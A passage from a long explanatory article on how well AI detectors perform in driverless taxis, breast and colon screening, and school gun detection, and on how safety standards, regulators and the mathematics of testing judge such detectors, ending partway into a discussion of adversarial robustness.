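A driverless taxi has no human driver to correct a missed detection, although remote staff can assist it. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo because other operators publish little or nothing about how far they drive.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates with rates for human drivers derived from police reports and state mileage figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

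A newer comparison from outside the company is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

The main difficulty was deciding which incidents to count. Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of every incident from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors and counted doubtful cases as crashes.

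The result depends heavily on which incidents are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads, of which the researchers judged 25 clearly reportable and 39 possibly so. The crash rate is 0.5 per million miles if only the 25 are counted and 7.4 if all 372 are. The second rate is higher than the human rate, but that comparison includes every light touch by a Waymo and only those human crashes that were reported to the police.

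A rough check supports the researchers' sorting. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the federal reports for 68 per cent of the clear cases, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 16 per cent of those the researchers excluded. Applying these shares to Waymo's driverless incidents gives about 83 with police involvement, or 1.7 per million miles, which is still about 60 per cent below the human rate.

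The mix of cities does not explain the gap. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Austin had two crashes. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67 per cent.

Road type may explain part of the difference. The study left out motorways for both groups, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. If Waymo also did more of its driving on slow streets, the two groups faced different risks, but no mileage figures by speed limit exist to check this.

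Fifty million miles is too few to show whether Waymo has fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four reportable crashes with pedestrians and two or three with cyclists. It had one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The estimate for cyclists ranges from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many, so the IIHS data neither confirm nor contradict the large reductions in Waymo's own study.

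Waymo's record is also too short to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in about 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result.

Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, but that figure overstates how safely its cars drove. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so fewer people could have been hurt.

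Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, although chance could account for the difference. If false alarms often made Waymo's cars brake unnecessarily, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, a figure based on two crashes.

Crash rates depend on the car's speed, its planning software, its several kinds of sensor and its never being drunk or tired, so they do not measure the detector alone. One company's rate also does not apply to other companies. General Motors' Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco too, and stopped in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it had not published its mileage.

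Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, so the IIHS study covers less than a fifth of them. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a crash in which a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is difficult because there are too few radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Even with two readers, German screening found only about 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

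A Swedish trial added AI to this process and randomly assigned women to screening with or without it, which makes the comparison much stronger than those for cars. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). For the other half, two radiologists read the images without AI.

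Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
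|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Found later, before the next screening | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The table shows that most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 women. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier is a real benefit. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

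The trial found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the data do not establish the reduction that press reports claimed. The trial was designed to test whether AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and AI narrowly met that standard. This is still a strong result for a method that needs far less of radiologists' time.

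False alarms are frequent but manageable. In the trial's interim analysis, the programme recalled 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group for further tests, and about 6 of them had cancer. The other 16 or so had an anxious wait and an unnecessary examination.

Trials of the software on its own measure only its accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The system would also have recalled more women, 6.5 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent. How much patients benefit from the higher detection rate depends on how radiologists use the system's output.

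Radiologists sometimes miss more cancers when they use AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment on 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. With AI, the readers' sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 per cent, while their specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. The software was set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it may have made the readers too reluctant to recall patients in this experiment, where cancer was common.

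Sánchez describes two smaller experiments on what happens when the software is wrong. In one, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. In the other, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

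Both experiments contained far more AI errors than real screening does, so they do not estimate the harm in practice. They do show that a detector can influence a radiologist, who may be less likely to find a cancer that the detector has not marked. The Swedish trial's results included this effect and were still favourable overall, at least with the moderately to highly experienced radiologists who took part.

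### Colonoscopy and doctors' own skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss as many as 26 per cent of them. A detector draws a box around a suspected growth on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove it.

Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A patient counts once whether the doctor finds one of four adenomas or all four, so the rate does not measure recall. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients in which a detector raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials, and the three products with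 the best-supported results raised the rate by 15 to 26 per cent relative to ordinary colonoscopy.

The gain is smaller where doctors are already good. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 patients at four high-performing Taiwanese hospitals. The adenoma detection rate was 58.5 per cent with the detector and 53.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among less experienced doctors, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the detector.

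With the detector, doctors found 0.21 more adenomas per examination, and about three-quarters of these measured 5 millimetres or less. There was no clear difference in the number of advanced adenomas found, the most worrying kind (0.26 per examination with the detector and 0.24 without). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a similar pattern in pooled data on more than 30,000 people. The share of adenomas that doctors missed fell from 35.3 to 16.1 per cent, but the share of patients with an advanced growth detected rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent.

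False alarms did little harm in Taiwan. Doctors removed harmless growths from 4.6 per cent of patients examined with the detector and 4.1 per cent of those examined without it, and examinations with the detector took 49 seconds longer. Follow-up was a larger burden. Under US guidelines, 10.4 per cent of patients in the detector group needed a repeat examination within three to five years, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others. Current guidance neither recommends nor discourages routine use, because nobody has yet shown that finding more small adenomas prevents cancer.

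Detectors may also affect how well doctors work without them. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall.

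In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no such decline at a Japanese hospital that put detectors in half of its examination rooms. They followed detection rates for three years and analysed 4,712 patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and the others showed no significant change. Working regularly in both kinds of room may have kept the doctors in practice, but this may not explain the different results, because the Polish doctors also continued to do some examinations without AI. The Japanese study is longer and larger, though it comes from a single hospital, so a loss of skill is possible but far from established.

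### Gun detection in schools

Gun detectors run on a school's existing security cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says more than 600 US schools use its product. When the software flags a possible gun, the company's staff check the image and can pass it to the school, whose officials decide whether to involve the police.

On 20 October 2025 the system flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland who was eating crisps while waiting for a lift home. Police handcuffed and searched the student and three friends at gunpoint, according to a lawsuit the four filed in November 2026. The state's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movements and the object's position and reflective surface together triggered the alert, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

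The false box was only the start of the failure. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

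Human reviewers corrected the detector's error within two minutes, but the correction did not reach everyone who had received the alert. The inspector general found that people who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation notice. Another Maryland district, Charles County, sends alerts from the same product only to its security team and says it has had no false positives, according to an article that FOP Lodge 4 reposted.

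According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a gun, but the inspector general's findings make that score hard to trust. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it forwarded to the Baltimore County schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. Not all of the other alerts were plain errors, since some involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

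Human review also failed at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. A detector from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the company's analysts did not stop the alert before the school went into lockdown (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms.

Misses are harder to count because armed attacks are rare. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot two students at Antioch High School in Nashville, one of them fatally. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alarm. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes the company as saying that no camera running the software had the brandished gun in view. A wounded student sued Omnilert in May 2026, arguing that the company had not adequately disclosed such limits.

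If the company is right, the detector did not misjudge an image, and a test of its recall on visible guns would not have revealed the problem. The attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even an alert sent as soon as the gun became visible might have come too late.

*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a school district whose gun detector identified six real guns. But Undark found little or no evidence that the technology has prevented a shooting. In Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, David Riedman, who maintains a database of US school shootings, questions the need for such detectors, saying that no shooting in the database involved a lack of notification.

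### What the successful uses have in common

The clearest benefits come from emergency braking in good light, Waymo's taxis and breast screening. In each, the detector works alongside or in place of people who make many mistakes. Drivers get tired and distracted, and two Swedish radiologists together missed about a quarter of cancers. A detector with a substantial miss rate can still do better than people or catch some of what they miss.

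How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Cancer screening can tolerate three for each cancer because the next step is another examination. An alert from a gun detector may bring armed officers, and real guns make up a tiny share of what it flags. The benefit of gun detectors is also hard to measure because shootings are rare. Cancer appears in several of every 1,000 women screened, so a trial could count the results within a few years, but no school district will ever have enough shootings for such a trial.

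A person who can step in is often the main safeguard, but this works only if that person learns of the problem in time and does not fail in the same situations as the detector. At Kenwood, and apparently in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, a warning came late or not at all. Drivers on dark roads fail when the detector does, and so did the British readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

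Waymo's record shows that a self-driving car does not need a human driver on standby if several kinds of sensor, a limited set of streets and the ability to stop fill part of that driver's role. Some medical software also works alone within narrow limits. Sánchez cites a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. In a trial with 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent.

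These conditions do not fully explain why organisations buy detectors. Colonoscopy meets all of them, yet the benefit of detectors to patients remains uncertain. Schools have installed gun detectors without good evidence that they work, partly because the software runs on cameras the schools already own. Baltimore County pays $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

The same reasoning suggests how reliable a detector would have to be on machinery, railways and aircraft. A factory press can stop in a fraction of a second, and a false alarm only interrupts production. But many presses already have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything blocks a beam. It cannot distinguish a hand from a cardboard box, but it rarely misses either, so a camera-based detector would have to be as reliable as the light curtain, not just as reliable as a person.

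Trains and aircraft need much earlier warning. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.9 metres per second squared takes about 1.1 kilometres to stop. At that distance, a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 30-degree view would show a standing adult about six pixels tall. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 100 metres a second each are 6 kilometres apart 30 seconds before they meet. The same camera would show a 10-metre wingspan at that distance as about six pixels wide. On COCO, even the best detectors are much less accurate on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

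## How safety standards and regulators treat detectors

Crash records and medical trials show how a detector performed once people were using it. Engineers and regulators have to judge it before release, and their usual methods assume that people wrote the software line by line.

In classical safety engineering, each requirement corresponds to a particular piece of code. If a car must brake when an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance, a reviewer can find and read the lines that compare the two distances, then confirm that a test has run each one.

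A learned detector consists of general code that multiplies and adds, and millions of numbers set by training, with no lines specifically for recognising a pedestrian. Almost any image runs almost all of that code, so one photograph of an empty road can achieve nearly full code coverage, the share of lines that the tests have run. The effects of a repair are also hard to contain. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can retest the parts that depend on it, but retraining a detector may change every number in the network and put all the earlier test results in doubt.

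### How much testing can prove

The obvious alternative is to ignore what is inside the detector and test it until its failure rate is known. Suppose it fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 2.996 / n, or about 3/n.

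An engineer who tests a detector on 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below one in 1,000, but showing that the rate is much lower takes far more trials.

| Claim | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians missed | 3,000 pedestrians |
| Fewer than 4.06 crashes per million miles, the human rate in the IIHS study of Waymo | 740,000 miles |
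| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Less than one failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The third row comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) and is based on the death rate on American roads. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Even a good fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and a fleet twice as safe would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

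The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. A thousand frames of one person crossing a road count as little more than one trial, and miles driven on dry, sunny streets give little evidence of how a detector performs in fog. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the total in the table, but the company changed its software and added cities over that period, so those miles were not all trials of the same system.

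Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may not be possible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until large numbers of them are on the road. Anyone who approves a car before then needs other evidence, and the industry's standards mostly address what that evidence should be.

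### A pedestrian missed at dusk

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk. The camera works and the computer runs the software as written, but the detector gives the pedestrian a score of 0.3. The threshold is 0.5, so the car does not brake.

Engineers working under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, look for faults such as a cracked sensor, corrupted memory or a programming mistake. They grade each hazard from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. If the driver is responsible for braking, a backup system's failure to detect a pedestrian usually gets a low grade, while an unwanted emergency stop on a motorway may get a higher one. In a driverless taxi, the same missed pedestrian would be graded near the top of the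 scale. However, a detector can miss a pedestrian at dusk even when nothing has broken, and a search for faults would not reveal this problem.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs without any fault. For example, a detector working as designed might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The combination of dusk and a dark coat is a triggering condition, meaning that it exposes a weakness in the system. Engineers who know of the condition can add a sensor, retrain the detector, lower the detection threshold or exclude dusk from the operating domain. They must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable under a criterion that the company chooses and justifies.

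The harder part of ISO 21448 concerns dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. Engineers look for them through varied road tests and simulation. By the 3/n rule, if 10,000 hours of driving reveal no new dangerous condition, such conditions could still occur as often as once every 3,300 hours, or about once a day across a large fleet.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the learned component. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. A team following it would turn "detect pedestrians" into a measurable requirement, such as a minimum recall for people within 40 metres at stated light levels. The team would then check whether the training and test images include enough people in dark clothes at dusk, whether the labels are right, and whether the two sets are separate. This restores some of the lost traceability, because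 a reviewer can follow a requirement to a set of images and a test result, but it does not explain why the detector gave a particular pedestrian a confidence score of 0.3.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would apply to the taxi but not to an ordinary car with emergency braking. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. One claim might be that the taxi avoids pedestrians at every light level in its operating domain, supported by recall figures, track tests and an analysis of what lidar adds at dusk. Independent assessors check the argument for gaps. The developer also chooses what to measure once the taxi is in service, so a missed pedestrian at dusk counts as evidence against a particular claim even if nobody is hurt.

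All four are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Together they cover the dusk case fairly well, but none specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

### Aviation

Aviation has a much stricter target. A failure that would destroy a large airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That rate is too low to test directly, as the last row of the table shows, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backups. They don't assign a failure probability to software, and rely instead on disciplined development, including tracing requirements through to code.

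The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute for conventional software assurance when a component uses machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance, covers systems that assist a pilot or share tasks with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal version of the guidance.

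An applicant seeking approval for a detector that finds the runway for a pilot first defines the detector's operating domain by quantities such as distance, sun angle and visibility, then shows that the images cover that domain, including difficult combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. After training, the applicant tests the network on separate images, converts it for the aircraft's computer, and tests it again. The second test would reveal conversion failures like the one that ruined D-FINE's score.

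EASA's guidance also calls for a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do in operation than in testing. This is more demanding than anything in the car standards, though the bound is valid only if the images in the dataset are representative of what the network will see in flight. The larger difference is that EASA certifies an aircraft design before it carries passengers, while American carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards.

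### The American braking rule

US law requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which in practice means tests that a car passes or fails. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), issued in 2024, sets such tests for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, and notes that 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The agency refused requests to exempt driverless cars.

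A car must warn the driver and then stop or slow without touching a mannequin. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these pedestrian tests:

| Pedestrian | Mannequin | Car's top speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Crossing from the left, at 8 km/h | Adult | 60 km/h | Day |
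| Stepping out from behind parked cars | Child | 50 km/h | Day |
| Standing in the car's path | Adult | 55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walking ahead of the car | Adult | 65 km/h | Day and dark |

In the child test, with the parked cars as close to the test car's path as the rule permits, the child comes into view about 1.7 seconds before reaching the middle of that path. At 50 km/h the car covers 23 metres in that time and needs at least 10 metres to stop. That leaves just under a second to detect the child, confirm the detection and build up full braking. A tracker that waited half a second before confirming an object would use about half of that time.

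The dark tests are demanding too, with no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light and separate runs on low and high beams. The daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux. Dusk and a street lit to 10 or 20 lux both fall between these limits, so no test covers the pedestrian in the dark coat. This gap matters because cars do not always perform better as the light improves, as the Honda in Kidd and Spivey's tests showed.

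The rule includes no tests in rain or fog, with a dirty sensor, facing a low sun, or with a child in the dark. It includes two tests for false alarms, one with a steel plate lying on the road and one with a gap between two parked cars. It also requires a warning light when the system malfunctions, including when something blocks a sensor.

A pass is weak evidence of statistical reliability. By the 3/n rule, a car that avoids the mannequin in 30 runs out of 30 could still hit it in up to 10 per cent of runs. The mannequin, its clothes and the empty track also vary far less than real streets.

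The compliance deadline is still 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones, but it may change. Carmakers petitioned against the rule in 2024 and sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline to 1 September 2031. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the delay sound final.

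NHTSA wants to delay the rule because automatic emergency braking has progressed less than it expected. In 2024 the agency had pointed to cars from 2019 and 2020 that repeatedly avoided the test mannequin, and it thought most cars would need only new software. But in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. The agency fears that some models could become illegal to sell, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. The carmakers' association calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary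 and dangerous.

The Subaru in Kidd and Spivey's tests braked well in the dark, but only from 25 mph (40 km/h). A car at 60 km/h needs more than twice the distance to stop.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups.

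As of early December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to any detector. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, days before the first of them would have applied. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they were postponed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

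| Where the detector works | Original date | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in managing road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machinery | 2 August 2027 | Equivalent duties to come through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | None | Article 15 does not apply directly |

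Breast-screening software therefore falls under Article 15 from August 2028, but a provider can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before then, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The machinery row is new because the amendment moved machines to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which already held cars and aircraft. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that section, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The European Commission must instead write them into the machinery rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that this spares manufacturers a second assessment but keeps the requirements. Article 15 does not apply to a car's detection of a pedestrian at dusk. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, but it has no deadline for doing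 so.

### Process or numbers

Critics object that most of these documents prescribe a process and contain very few numbers. A company can follow ISO 21448 with a risk criterion it chose for itself, write a long safety case under UL 4600, and still sell a detector that misses a third of pedestrians at dusk. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is also vague until the technical standards arrive. Assessors may also settle for good paperwork because it is easier to check than the quality of the detector.

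Defenders can reply that a numerical requirement strict enough to matter is often impossible to verify before release, as the 275-million-mile figure shows. Requirements that are easy to verify may also measure the wrong thing. COCO AP, for instance, does not account for how close a missed pedestrian was, and a fixed track test gives carmakers an incentive to tune their systems to one mannequin.

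The history of FMVSS 127 supports both sides. NHTSA first proposed that the brakes should work to some degree at all speeds and in all conditions, even untested ones. The carmakers' association objected that a requirement without a defined test is not objective. The National Transportation Safety Board warned that untested abilities "remain only presumed". In the final rule, NHTSA capped the speeds and limited the requirement to the conditions of its track tests. Read literally, the rule no longer requires the brakes to work at dusk. The insistence on objective tests produced a rule that carmakers cannot satisfy with paperwork, but it also created this gap.

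The critics have the better case on disclosure. Regulators could require companies to disclose recall separately for adults and children, by day, dusk and night, with the number of independent people tested, without needing 275 million miles of driving first. Process standards already lead companies to collect such figures, but mostly for themselves and their assessors. American oversight of driverless cars has become lighter in this respect. In 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments, as Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports.

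### Accidents and attacks

Car standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 covers weaknesses that ordinary conditions expose and explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers those threats. Engineers using it list what an attacker might want to damage, trace the possible attack routes, and rate each by its impact and by the time, skill and equipment it would take. They rate feasibility because attacks usually have no meaningful frequency to measure. The 3/n rule, which bounds the failure rate after n trials without a failure, does not help because it assumes that future trials resemble past ones, and an attacker looks for inputs unlike those already tested.

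UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a legal condition for selling vehicles in many countries, though not in the United States. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks and must show that it has dealt with them in each type of vehicle. The regulation's list of threats mentions interference with sensors, but it mostly covers intrusions into a car's electronics and threats involving hacked servers, wireless links, software updates and stolen data.

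If a detector misses a stop sign because mud covers part of it, the case belongs to the engineers working on ISO 21448, but if someone has stuck on a printed pattern designed to cause the same miss, it belongs to the security team. That team's methods were developed for networks and software, and the pattern does not touch the car's electronics. If the two teams seldom talk, each may assume that the other has tested for such patterns.

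Article 15 of the AI Act covers deliberate manipulation as well as ordinary errors and faults. The manipulation it covers includes tampering with training data and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. A provider of breast-screening software will have to address both kinds of failure from August 2028, but the article sets no minimum performance level for either.

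## How deliberate manipulation differs from ordinary failure

Mud lands on a stop sign by chance, regardless of which detector the next car uses, but someone trying to hide the sign from a detector can test many patterns and keep one that makes it fail. Tests on muddy signs therefore provide little evidence of how the detector will handle that pattern, even if the mud and the pattern alter the image by the same amount.

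### Two averages and a maximum

Researchers express the difference between deliberate manipulation and ordinary failure with a loss, a number that is high when a model is wrong about an image and low when it is right. The simplest loss is 1 when the model misses a stop sign and 0 when it detects one.

| Property | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Benign reliability | E[ L(θ, x, y) ] |
| Corruption robustness | E[ L(θ, c(x), y) ] |
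| Adversarial robustness | E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], over all δ in S |

Here L is the loss, x is an image, y is the correct answer for it, and θ is the set of numbers in the network that training adjusts. E is the average over the images the system processes in use. For corruption robustness, c is a random corruption such as fog or noise, and E also averages over the corruptions. For adversarial robustness, δ is a change to the pixels, S is the set of changes the adversary may make, and "max" selects the change in S that produces the highest loss for that particular image.

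*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defined corruption robustness this way, but used accuracy instead of loss. The formula with the maximum comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Both papers concern classifiers, but the formulas also apply to a detector once someone chooses a loss for its boxes.

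Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in 20 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, and still misses those 20 under any change. S contains 100 changes, and each of the other 980 photographs has exactly one change in S that causes a miss. The expected loss is 0.02 on the ordinary photographs and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03, with a random change from S. It is 1 with the worst change for each photograph, because the detector then misses every sign.

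*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers, treats the chance of an error under random changes as a separate property, called probabilistic robustness. In the example, that chance is 1 per cent for most photographs, although the worst change always causes an error.

An altered road sign does not quite match the formula, because the adversary cannot choose a new change for each frame. One fixed alteration has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches, which is harder than the formula implies. But most studies limit S to changes that alter each pixel only slightly, while an alteration to a sign may change a few pixels a great deal.

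The maximum is also much harder to measure than the averages. An engineer can estimate an average from a random sample, but has to search for the worst change. Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain a given search has found it, so a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

All three formulas apply to a model that is already trained, so they do not cover tampering with the training data, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats as a separate threat.

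### Ten thousand small changes

A very simple model shows why the worst change to an image can do much more damage than a random one. The model multiplies each of the image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above a cut-off. Suppose every pixel becomes one level brighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 255.

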